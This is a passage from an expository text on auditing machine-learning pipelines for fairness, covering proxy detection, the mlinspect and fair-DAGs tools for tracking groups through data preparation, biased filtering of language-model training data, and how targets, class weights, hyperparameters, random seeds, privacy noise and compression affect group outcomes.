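Removing a protected attribute can even create unfairness. Teuber and Beckert give the example of an insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only engine power, which equals 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness. Gender is 0 or 1, and aggressiveness ranges from 0 to 1. If two drivers are equally aggressive, the one with gender 1 has the more powerful engine and may pay more. With engine power as the only input, gender affects what about 36% of drivers pay. An insurer that also knows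 gender can subtract its effect and charge equally aggressive drivers the same.

### Finding proxies inside a model

An inspector therefore has to look for proxies as well as protected attributes. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) split a program into a sub-computation p₁ and the rest, p₂, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. In the bank's model, p₁ could be the test "does the applicant live in the north?" They call p₁ a proxy use if its result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the decision.

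They measure the association between the result X and the protected attribute Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once X is known, H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure d is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. In the bank example, the 80/20 split makes H(Z | X) and H(X | Z) 0.72 bits each and H(X, Z) 1.72 bits, so d = 1 − 1.44/1.72 ≈ 0.16.

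Influence is the probability that a swap changes the decision:

ι(p₁, p₂) = P[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ]

Here x and x′ are two people chosen at random. The calculation keeps everything about the first person except the result of p₁, which it takes from the second. The bank's model bases its decision only on area, and two random applicants live in different areas half the time, so the influence is 0.5.

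The inspector chooses a minimum for each measure, ε for association and δ for influence. The algorithm then checks every sub-computation in the model and reports those that meet both minimums. It needs the model's code and a dataset that includes the protected attribute, which a lender may not have.

This method can find a proxy that an outcome audit would miss. In an example adapted from Datta and colleagues, a bank offers loans to people in mostly white postcodes if they are keen to borrow, and to people in mostly Black postcodes if they are not. If half of each group is keen, both get offers at the same rate, but most Black applicants who get an offer do not want the loan. The postcode test inside the program is strongly associated with race and can change any decision, so the algorithm reports it.

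Datta and colleagues also tried the method on the Adult dataset, about 48,000 records with personal details and income. They removed gender and trained a decision tree to predict incomes above $50,000, which they treated as loan approvals. The algorithm singled out the first test in the tree, on relationship status. Its values included "husband" and "wife", so the column still revealed most people's gender.

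The algorithm examines one expression at a time, so it can miss weak proxies that form a strong proxy when combined. Yeom and colleagues solved this problem for linear models, where a proxy can combine any fraction of each variable's contribution. They measure association as the squared correlation with the protected attribute, and influence as the variance of the combination divided by the variance of the model's output. In the crime model, a combination of 58 variables had an association with race of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. The strongest single variable had an association of 0.73, so checking the columns one by one would have understated the association.

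Another limitation is that the verdict depends on how someone wrote the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements for proxy use, one of which is that an input with no effect should not change the verdict. Their definition therefore refers to the program's text. As a result, two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts, and a programmer who wants to hide a proxy can rearrange the code. According to the companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), the method's running time grows with the number of expressions, the number of ways to split the program and the size of the dataset. The method covers decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists, but not deep neural networks.

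### When a proxy is justified

Almost anything useful for predicting repayment is associated with some protected attribute, so banning all proxies would rule out most models. Datta and colleagues leave people to decide which proxies are acceptable. Their definition represents these people as a "normative judgment oracle" that accepts or rejects each proxy. They note that US courts have not treated hair style as a proxy for race, however strong the correlation, because people choose it. Business necessity can also excuse a proxy, although US lenders need this defence less now that the effects test is gone from the main credit regulation.

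Some variables are hard to judge because they are relevant to the decision but may themselves reflect discrimination. Datta and colleagues removed gender from a Japanese dataset of 125 credit applications and trained a decision tree on the remaining data. The tree first tested whether the applicant was jobless. Joblessness was more strongly associated with gender (0.020) than the tree's decisions were (0.005). The researchers suggest that a lender could defend this test because having a job helps people repay. A critic could reply that if employers turn women away, the lender penalises those women a second time.

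Yeom and colleagues turn such a defence into a rule. The inspector exempts one variable, and a proxy is acceptable if it stops being a proxy without that variable and its association with the protected attribute is not much stronger than the variable's own. They tested the rule on an approximation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They exempted gang membership as a plausible cause of violence, and every remaining proxy for race had an association below 0.033. But the exemption is sound only if the gang records are equally accurate for everyone. If the police listed Black residents as gang members on weaker evidence, the rule would allow the bias the inspector is looking for.

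It helps to check whether the variable still predicts the outcome within each group. In the bank example, the officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B in both areas. The area therefore added only information about ethnicity, and the bank could not defend it as a sign of creditworthiness. Passing this check is not enough to justify a variable, however. Joblessness, for example, might pass because it predicts missed payments among both women and men.

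Teuber and Beckert propose writing any exceptions as a formal rule that sorts applicants into classes. A tool then checks that a protected attribute changes the decision only when it also changes the applicant's class. In their example, a bank demands a higher credit score from applicants near retirement, so age matters only for older people whose scores fall between the normal and the higher threshold. The tool can prove that age has no effect elsewhere, but not that the exception is fair. They worry that companies will use such proofs as a seal of approval, and recommend publishing every assumption with the result so that others can challenge it.

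## Tracing groups of people through the data pipeline

Data-flow tracking follows columns, so it can prove that a loan model never uses ethnicity, but it can't show that a join left a third of one ethnic group out of the training data. To find such data distribution bugs, an inspector has to follow the rows by running the code on real records and counting the members of each group before and after every step.

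### A worked count

Suppose the bank starts with 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The program tries to match them to credit bureau records and succeeds for 95% of group A and 70% of group B. It then keeps only applicants from certain counties, which leaves 80% of the matched applicants in group A and 50% of those in group B. Seven of the 70 people left in group B never stated their group, and the last step fills each blank with the most common value, which is A.

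| After this step | Group A | Group B | B's share | Relative change in B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | |
| Join | 760 | 140 | 15.6% | −22% |
| County filter | 608 | 70 | 10.3% | −34% |
| Filling in blanks | 615 | 63 | 9.3% | −10% |

Neither the join nor the filter uses the group column, but together they remove 65% of group B and only 24% of group A. The join keeps 70% of B and 95% of A, a ratio of 0.74. The filter then keeps 50% of the remaining members of B and 80% of those of A, a ratio of 0.63. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.46, so B's size relative to A is less than half what it was at the start.

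The losses weaken the evaluation as well as the training. If the bank sets aside a fifth of the final table as a test set, that set will contain about 13 people recorded as B. If half of them would repay, each wrongly refused applicant raises the group's false negative rate by about 15 percentage points, so the bank can hardly tell whether its model treats the group fairly.

A group can also be too small even when its share of the data is right. A training set that is 0.2% Native American may match the population, but a model can still ignore so few records as outliers, according to an article in the course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle* (Stoyanovich, 2024). An inspector should therefore write down counts as well as percentages.

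Filling in blanks is the hardest of these steps to check. Before this step, the group column contains 608 A's, 63 B's and 7 blanks. A tool that counts recorded values will show that the seven blanks became A's, but finding out that those seven people belonged to B requires a second source, such as the original application forms.

More elaborate ways of filling in blanks have similar problems. Schelter and Stoyanovich note that models that predict a missing category usually choose only among the most frequent ones, so they never assign anyone to a small group. If a form offers only "male" and "female", a non-binary person may leave the field blank, and any method that fills it in from the existing values will be wrong. Some blanks are correct, as when a homeless person has no address.

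Encoding usually leaves the number of rows unchanged but can make people indistinguishable. A program that replaces postcodes with regions merges rich and poor neighbourhoods. In scikit-learn's one-hot encoder, the setting `handle_unknown="ignore"` encodes a category absent from the training data as zeros in every column for that feature. If the county filter removed every farm worker from the training data, the model would later receive a farm worker's application with no occupation.

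### Measured losses in two public datasets

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) automated this kind of count in *Fairness-Aware Instrumentation of Preprocessing Pipelines for Machine Learning*. The user gives their library, fair-DAGs, a Python script and names the target and protected attributes. The library derives a data-flow graph from the script's syntax tree and adds code that profiles the data going into and out of selected operations. "DAG" stands for "directed acyclic graph", a graph whose arrows never form a loop.

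This kind of tracing was tested on a script from earlier fairness research that uses the Adult income data. One line, `raw_data.dropna()`, deletes every row with a missing value, which removed 1,647 rows, or 7.2% of the data. Among people with incomes above $50,000, it removed 6% of the women and 3.9% of the men. The losses were larger for some combinations of attributes. The line removed 17.1% of low-income women in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, compared with 8.9% of low-income white women.

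The model trained on the remaining rows had a higher false positive rate for women. The experiment does not show that the deletion caused this, since women were already a minority of high earners in the data. The published percentages imply that the line removed only about 50 or 60 high-earning women, which seems too few to explain much.

The second dataset concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It covers 6,889 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had filtered these records before analysing them, for instance by keeping only defendants whose COMPAS screening took place within 30 days of arrest. Yang and colleagues found that this date rule removed 18.5% of the men and 16.7% of the women with high risk scores, and they judged the losses relatively even across groups. A filter can remove a lot of data without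 changing the proportions much, but an inspector has to count the records removed from each group to know whether it has.

### How mlinspect follows each row

Two members of that team, Stoyanovich and Schelter, later built mlinspect with Stefan Grafberger. The user names the script and the checks to run, and doesn't need to edit the script. The first version of mlinspect rewrote the script's syntax tree, wrapping every function call in other calls that captured its arguments before it ran and its result afterwards.

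A 2022 journal article describes a faster design. The tool now inserts only two calls into the tree, one before the user's code and one after it. The first replaces supported functions in pandas and scikit-learn with modified versions, a technique called monkey patching. Stoyanovich and her co-authors found the new design more than ten times faster than the original in a deliberately unfavourable test.

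When the bank's script calls `merge`, the modified function runs instead:

1. It adds a temporary column of row identifiers to both tables.
2. It calls the original `merge`.
3. It uses the identifiers to work out which input rows produced each output row, then deletes the temporary columns, so the script receives the table it expected.
4. It adds a "join" to the data-flow graph, with arrows from the two operations that produced the input tables, and notes the line of code.

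The tool builds the graph while the script runs, so it can handle loops and conditions. However, the graph includes only the branches that ran. A bank whose script processes business and personal customers in separate branches would have to run the inspection on both.

The tool also attaches annotations to rows, such as an identifier or a person's age group. The modified functions pass each annotation on to the output rows, so a row produced by a join carries the identifiers of the two rows it came from. If the script deletes the `age_group` column early, the table can no longer be used to count people by age, but the annotations still record each person's group.

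After each operation the tool counts the groups and calculates

relative change = (share after − share before) / share before

The tool warns the user if the relative change in a group's share is below a threshold, which Stoyanovich and her co-authors set at −0.3. Their example has six patients, three aged 20 and three aged 60. A county filter leaves one of the younger patients and two of the older ones. The younger group's share falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a relative change of about −0.33, so the tool gives a warning.

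### What the warning threshold lets through

In the bank example, only the county filter would trigger a warning. The join removes 30% of group B but reduces its share by only 22%, which is within the limit. If three steps in a row each reduced a group's share by 25%, the share would fall from 20% to 8.4% without any warning. A participant in the tool's user study raised this problem, and Stoyanovich and her co-authors confirm that the tool misses such gradual losses. An inspector can catch them by comparing the first table with the last one.

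The rule is also not very sensitive to filters that remove few people. Suppose a filter deletes ten of the original 1,000 applicants, all from group B. The group's share falls from 20% to 19.2%, a relative change of only −4%. For such cases, mlinspect has a separate check that compares each group's probability of removal, here 5% for B and zero for A.

By the same arithmetic, the losses in the Adult data would not trigger a warning. Deleting incomplete rows changed women's share of high earners by about −2%, and the share of low-income Asian and Pacific Islander women in the whole dataset by about −11%. Moving the threshold closer to zero, for example to −0.01, would catch these losses but raise more false alarms, particularly in small tables. The rule does not adjust for sample size, and the warning in the six-patient illustration depends on a single person, so an inspector should check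 the counts behind any warning before calling it a bug.

### The six issues in the healthcare example

Grafberger and colleagues demonstrate the tool on their medical pipeline, which must achieve equal false negative rates for every combination of age group and race. The script has six places where something may go wrong:

| Step in the script | Possible problem | What mlinspect does |
|---|---|---|
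| Join patients to their clinical histories | Some groups may lack a matching history more often | Compares group shares before and after |
| Drop the age column | Later changes in the age mix become hard to notice | Keeps each patient's age group as an annotation |
| Keep only certain counties | Counties may differ in age and race | Compares group shares before and after |
| Fill blanks in `race` with the most common value | Minority patients may become members of the majority | Compares group shares before and after |
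| Use `race` as a feature | The law may forbid it | Searches the names of the features |
| Replace surnames with word embeddings | Rare non-Western names may have no embedding, which can make predictions less accurate | Counts the missing embeddings |

These checks differ in how much they prove. Comparing shares measures an actual change in the data. The search for forbidden features checks only feature names, so it would miss the bank's `segment` column, which contained the customer's sex. Counting missing embeddings shows how many patients are affected, but the inspector still has to find out which groups they belong to.

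Row annotations let the data scientist meet the requirement to measure error rates by race even if race is banned as a feature. The data scientist can remove race from the features while the tool carries it alongside each row and saves a table containing only each prediction and the patient's groups.

Grafberger, Guha and colleagues (2021) also show a repair in *mlinspect*. In their demonstration data, filtering by county distorts the racial mix because county is correlated with race. The user adds another county to the list, runs the script again and compares the new counts. This works if the list was arbitrary. If the hospital serves only the original counties, adding patients from elsewhere might restore the proportions but make the data less relevant to the people the model is for.

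### Running time, usability and blind spots

The tool does a fixed amount of extra work per row, so the time it adds grows in proportion to the size of the tables. Most of that time is spent reading the data, so a second or third check adds little. Stoyanovich and her co-authors also tested an experimental version, not included in the public release, that runs the checks as table operations rather than as ordinary Python code. With this version, operations on a million rows took 1.08 to 4.3 times as long as without inspection. For many systems the slowdown hardly matters, since training the model takes much longer than preparing the data.

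Six people with experience in data science or related fields tried the tool on two scripts, one with two planted bugs and the other with one. All six completed the tasks within half an hour and thought that adding their own counting code would have taken longer. However, the study had no comparison group, and the participants came from the researchers' professional networks. It shows that people can use the tool to find a bug when they know there is one, which is easier than inspecting a script that may have none.

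The most serious limitation is that the tool handles only declarative library code, which calls a library function such as `merge` instead of processing the data row by row. If a programmer writes a loop that copies acceptable applicants into a new list, there is no function call for the tool to recognise as a filter. The tool skips operations it does not recognise and analyses the rest.

Some common library functions were also missing. The article's list of supported functions includes `dropna` and filters written in square brackets, but not pandas's `query`, which also filters rows, or `fillna`, which fills in missing values. An inspector could get a clean result from a script that removes half of group B with `query`. The inspector can find the missing steps by comparing the graph with the source code, then do the counts for those steps by hand.

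When the script groups rows, for example to add up each customer's accounts, the tool treats the totals as a new data source and does not trace them back in detail. It also cannot trace anything that happens before the script starts. If the bank's database query selected only online applications, branch customers are missing from the first count. To detect this, the inspector has to compare the first table with a count of everyone who applied.

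### Measuring the effect of one step on decisions

A change in a group's share of the data may not change any of the model's decisions. If repayment depends on income in the same way in both groups, a model might learn the rule equally well from 63 members of B as from 200. A step that removes nobody can also change how the model treats a group, for example by combining several features into one.

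Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, measure the effect directly. They run a pipeline as written, run it again without one preprocessing step, and compare the predictions for the two groups. For demographic parity, the effect of the step is

effect = [SR with step − SR without step] for group B − [SR with step − SR without step] for group A

Suppose the bank's model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, which are the groups' selection rates (SR). After the bank removes the county filter and retrains the model, it approves 59% and 48%. The effect of the filter is (42 − 48) − (60 − 59) = −7 percentage points, so it widens the gap from 11 points to 18. The same subtraction works for false negative rates and other group measures. The bank must test both versions on the same applicants, or differences between the applicants could affect the result.

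The researchers applied the method to 69 steps in 37 pipelines. Filtering data, deleting incomplete rows and creating new features could all introduce bias. Resampling, which repeats or drops records to balance the classes, was especially unfair, and selecting a subset of the features often increased unfairness. Standardising numbers to a common scale was mostly harmless. A filter on the COMPAS data had almost no effect on fairness, which fits the roughly even losses that fair-DAGs found there.

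These patterns can help an inspector decide what to test first, but they don't replace testing. Biswas and Rajan found that the effect of a step depended on the dataset and the type of model, and that a later step could offset the unfairness of an earlier one. A programmer who deletes the later step because it looks unnecessary may bring back a bias that nobody had noticed.

Removing one step at a time can also miss overlapping causes. For example, the members of group B without a bureau record might all live outside the selected counties. If the bank removes only the filter or only the join, the other step still drops them, so each step appears harmless. Testing pairs of steps would reveal the overlap, but ten steps make 45 pairs, each needing its own run.

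Some steps cannot be removed. A logistic regression cannot take the word "employed" as an input, so the inspector has to replace the encoder. The test then compares two encoders, with no neutral baseline. Training also involves chance, so a one-point difference may disappear with another random seed. Running each version several times shows how much the results vary.

### From checks to suggested repairs

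*Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes the development of later tools that automate more of this work. All of them start with the kind of graph that mlinspect extracts. ArgusEyes uses this graph to screen pipelines during continuous integration, the automatic checks that run when a programmer submits a code change. A bank could use such a check to stop a new filter before it affected any applicant.

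The next tool in the series, Grafberger, Guha and colleagues' *mlwhatif*, runs altered versions of a pipeline so that data scientists don't have to rewrite these what-if analyses for each pipeline. For example, a user might ask how a fairness measure would change if the pipeline filled in missing values instead of deleting the rows. The tool changes the relevant part of the graph, runs the new version and reports the result. This is much the same experiment as removing a step by hand, but the tool saves time by computing only once the parts that several versions share.

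An inspector still has to know which question to ask. *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"* (Grafberger, Groth and Schelter, 2024) proposes removing that requirement as well, using hidden variants of the user's pipeline that run in the background. A shadow pipeline looks for a problem, traces it to particular rows or operations, tries out a repair and shows the user how much the repair would help.

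Their example is a program that looks for signs of depression in social media posts. One shadow pipeline searches for subsets of the test data on which the program does badly. It finds posts in languages other than English and tries translating them before the program analyzes them. Counting rows would not have revealed this problem, because the posts were still in the data.

So far this is mostly a proposal. The researchers wrote the speed-ups for three shadow pipelines by hand and tested them on 1,000 rows of synthetic data. Reusing earlier results made the first run up to 38 times faster, or up to 55 times faster with a stand-in for the model that needed less compute. After a small change to the code, updating was up to 626 times faster than starting again, and took less than a second in all but one case. The experiments measured speed, and they don't show how often the suggestions would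 be right or whether data scientists would follow them.

### Filters on text for language models

Developers of language models also filter their training data, which consists largely of web pages. A typical pipeline uses language identification to keep pages in the desired language, a blocklist to remove pages that contain certain words, and a quality classifier to keep pages that resemble a chosen set of good examples. An inspector can count pages before and after each filter, as with loan applicants.

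Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 English pages from the United States and 100,000 from Nigeria:

| Filter | US pages kept | Nigerian pages kept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |
| Blocklist | 94% | 90% | 0.96 |
| Quality classifier | 9% | 5% | 0.56 |
| All three | 8.0% | 3.8% | 0.48 |

Nigeria's share of the pages falls from 9.1% to 4.5%. Most of the change comes from the quality classifier, even though the difference there is only four percentage points. When a filter keeps very little, a small difference in percentage points can be a large proportional difference. Some quality filters used in practice are very strict. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released in 2024, contains about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the collection it was filtered from.

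Web pages aren't labeled with the author's ethnicity or home country, so researchers must estimate the group from the text or its source. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this in an audit of C4, a dataset Google made from a 2019 web crawl. The C4 pipeline deleted any page that contained a word from a public list of "bad words". The auditors recreated the data without this filter and used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page.

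The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Pages in African American English were therefore kept at 0.58 / 0.938 = 0.62 times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. By mlinspect's rule, the share of African American English fell by about 38%, which would trigger a warning. The share of Hispanic-aligned English fell by about 28%, which would be just short of the threshold.

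The dialect estimates are uncertain because the dialect model was trained on Twitter posts, which differ from web pages. Without relying on that model, the auditors also found that pages mentioning sexual orientations such as "lesbian" or "gay" were among the most likely to be removed. They read 50 removed pages for each of these two words and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

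Quality classifiers raise a different problem because their standard depends on which examples the developer calls good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter preferred articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy, so the preference is hard to defend as a side effect of choosing reliable text.

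For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites and extracted people's interests, social roles and locations. They then tested ten filters for quality or English on these pages. Some of the quality classifiers in effect selected certain topics, and language identification missed English pages from some parts of the world. Self-descriptions are probably more reliable than a guess from dialect, but they cover only people who run a website and describe themselves on it.

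In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the harmful-content filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the visibility of groups vulnerable to discrimination in the data. Other filters therefore share the problem found with C4's crude word list.

Measuring how such a filter affects the finished model is much harder than counting pages. Biswas and Rajan could retrain a small classifier in moments, but leaving one filter out of a language model's pipeline means paying for another training run. Developers can compare small models instead, though a large one might behave differently.

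A count of removed pages doesn't distinguish a hateful page about lesbians from a lesbian's page about her garden. To separate them, an inspector can have people label a sample of pages from before filtering as harmful or harmless, then compare removal rates for harmless pages between groups. This corresponds to equal opportunity in lending, with harmless pages in place of applicants who would repay. If the filter removes 20% of the harmless pages that mention gay people and 3% of other harmless pages, the developer can't attribute the gap to differences in the amount of harmful material.

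## Inspecting the prediction target, the training procedure and the evaluation code

Once an inspector knows who is in the training data, the next thing to find is the line that defines the target, also called the label. It is often short. In a health program it might be:

```python
y = claims.groupby("patient_id")["total_cost"].sum()
```

A model trained on this target predicts how much each patient will cost. If a hospital uses the predictions to find the patients who most need help, it is assuming that cost measures need.

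Even people trained in machine learning find targets hard to specify. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, asked 37 students on a graduate course to describe prediction tasks in fields of their choice. In the team that chose organ transplants, some students wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, and others that it would predict who would receive one. A hospital database can supply only the second target.

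### Health cost in place of health need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

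The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records. These covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The main test was whether patients with the same score were equally ill:

E[H | R = r, Black] = E[H | R = r, White]

R is the score, and H is health in the year that the score was meant to predict, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. The two sides were far from equal; at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

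When compared on cost instead of health, Black and White patients with similar scores were almost equal. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but the relationship between cost and health differed between them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

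They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

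Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, but the health model identified fewer of the most expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and calculated that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

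### What the code could have revealed

A reader of the code could have seen that the algorithm predicted spending and did not use race as an input. Anyone who also knew what hospitals used the scores for could have asked whether spending was the same for equally ill patients.

Answering that question required health records linked to race. The code could not have shown which group the target disadvantaged, and a quick look at the data might have suggested the wrong one. The average Black patient in the study cost more than the average White patient ($8,442 against $7,540), so a cost target could seem to favour Black patients. The disadvantage to Black patients appears only when equally ill people are compared.

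A replacement target needs the same scrutiny. A count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it may also understate the needs of people who see doctors less often. In the bank's loan program, the inspector should ask whether equally reliable borrowers are equally likely to have a payment recorded as more than 90 days late. They might not be if staff phone only some customers before the deadline.

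### Loss functions and class weights

The loss function turns a model's errors into a single number that training minimizes. It usually adds up the errors on all records, so a group with 5% of the records has little influence on the total. Class weights make errors on one outcome count more.

Suppose 80% of the bank's past borrowers repaid, and a programmer adds scikit-learn's setting `class_weight="balanced"` to catch more defaults. Each default now counts four times as much as each repaid loan. In a well-fitted logistic regression, this divides the estimated odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), by four. The program still approves applicants who score at least 0.75, which is odds of 3, so an applicant now needs true odds of at least 12, or a repayment probability of 12/13 ≈ 0.92.

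The programmer has raised the real cut-off from 75% to 92% without changing the threshold. If 60% of group A and 42% of group B are above the old cut-off, but only 30% and 12% are above the new one, the impact ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

Some loss functions include a term meant to reduce bias, but its presence in the code is not evidence that the model is fairer. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested 22 bias-reduction techniques on image classifiers. One was gradient reversal, which trains a network to keep the protected attribute out of its internal features. Bias amplification, the extent to which a model exaggerates an association in its data, averaged 8.7% over 16 runs with gradient reversal and 7.4% without it.

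### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that the programmer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for the settings that produce the smallest and largest gaps between groups. The tool keeps only settings whose accuracy is at most one percentage point below that of the defaults.

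One study tested five learning algorithms on six prediction tasks. For logistic regression on the Adult income data, it compared settings whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. Across these settings, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates ranged from 0.1 to 23 percentage points. The settings mattered less on the COMPAS data, where no comparable gap exceeded 6 points.

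Two settings repeatedly affected bias in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One, `max_features`, limits how many features the program considers at each split of a tree. Tighter limits were associated with more bias, perhaps because a tree that cannot use the most informative feature uses a proxy instead. Scikit-learn's default limit is the square root of the number of features, so it applies even if the bank's script doesn't set `max_features`.

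The other is the minimum size of a leaf, an end point of a tree where everyone gets the same prediction. If a leaf must contain at least 100 people, 40 women who share a pattern must be grouped with at least 60 other people, whose outcomes can determine the prediction for the whole leaf.

The search did no better when the tool also tracked which lines of the library's code ran. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from poor choices of settings rather than mistakes in the library. An inspector should therefore start with the few lines where the bank's script calls scikit-learn, rather than with scikit-learn's own source code.

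More recent tools use such searches to reduce bias. *FairRF* (d'Alosio and Moussa, 2026) searches for random forests that combine high accuracy with a small gap in selection rates, and offers the user several trade-offs between the two. It had a smaller gap than ordinary classifiers in seven of eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Its accuracy was significantly better in 19 of 32 comparisons, although precision and recall fell overall.

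FairRF also flips the protected attribute in some training records, so these results do not show how much the hyperparameters contributed. A complete search took about ten minutes. A lender that says it could not find a fairer model should be able to show that it tried something similar.

### Random seeds, data order and early stopping

The same script can produce different models from the same data if the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, which determines, for example, the order of the training records.

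In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to predict income from US census records, with 50 runs for each comparison. When they fixed the data order and varied only the initial weights, the fairness measure rose and fell at the same points in every run, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the initial weights and varied the data order, the correlation was 0.04.

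The order of the training records matters because a network adjusts its weights after each small batch, and the latest batches have the most influence. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the share of them whose prediction changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group.

A developer could exploit this by reordering the training data. The researchers made the gap between women and men much larger by changing the order of the records for a single epoch (one pass through the training data), with little effect on overall accuracy. An inspector should therefore check code that sets a custom order as carefully as code that removes records.

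Early stopping ends training once performance on the validation set stops improving. In these experiments, accuracy had settled by epoch 100, but the fairness measure kept changing until training ended at epoch 300, sometimes sharply from one epoch to the next. Stopping based on accuracy alone would have made the final model's fairness more or less a matter of chance.

The variation across late epochs closely matched the variation across separate runs. An inspector can therefore estimate run-to-run variation by saving the model after each epoch of a single run, which takes about a fiftieth of the computation of 50 runs. This may not work for models trained for only one or two epochs.

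Fixing the random seed does not always make results repeatable. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Qian and colleagues ran identical training jobs 16 times with the same seed, and in one case the gap in selection rates ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. In another, one run was within a 20% limit on disparate impact, at 17.9%, and a second exceeded it, at 20.4%.

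Some systems vary less. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports 20 runs, each with a different seed, of a pipeline that corrects a model's predictions after training. The results for gender and residency were the same every time. For age, only the results for the smallest category (778 people) changed, and its false positive rate moved by at most half a percentage point. The correction method chooses which group to adjust based on group size in the data, which does not depend on chance. An inspector can search the code for random steps to see where results could vary.

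### Privacy noise, compression and the decision threshold

Differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. For each record, the program calculates a gradient, which is the adjustment to the weights that would most reduce the error on that record. It shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, sums the gradients in the batch and adds random noise to the total.

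This can hurt small groups more. Suppose a batch has 95 records from group A and 5 from group B, the maximum gradient length is 1, and the noise is typically about 10 in size. Group A's gradients can add up to 95, far more than the noise, but group B's can add up to only 5. If the model still fits group B badly, its gradients are also longer and lose more when the program shortens them. The inspector should find the length limit and the noise level in the code, then compare each group's error rates with and without them.

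Compression makes a trained model smaller or faster, for instance by removing weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantization). Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, give a simple condition for when the resulting rounding errors matter. If a person's score is s, the threshold is t and the error is δ, the decision can change only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

Small numerical differences are more likely to change decisions for a group with many scores close to the threshold. The effect was small in most tests. Lowering only the precision of a 4-billion-parameter language model's calculations, with its weights unchanged, changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. No fairness verdict changed under the main tests.

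The result was different for a larger model that predicts whether people are employed. Compressing it to 8-bit weights and calculations raised the share of people it selected from 45% to 54% and reduced the gap between the sexes in selection rates from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the 5-point limit. But when Zhang and Chu made the compressed model select as many people as the original, the gap rose back above the limit. The compressed model had passed because it selected more people, so the inspector should check whether compression has shifted the scores relative to the threshold.

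A threshold copied from another program, or left at its default, can also make an audit almost meaningless. On the same employment task, the smaller model selected only about 71 of 75,763 people (0.094%) at a threshold of 0.5, although 45% were employed. The inspector should find out where the threshold came from and recalculate the group measures at nearby values.

### Testing one training choice

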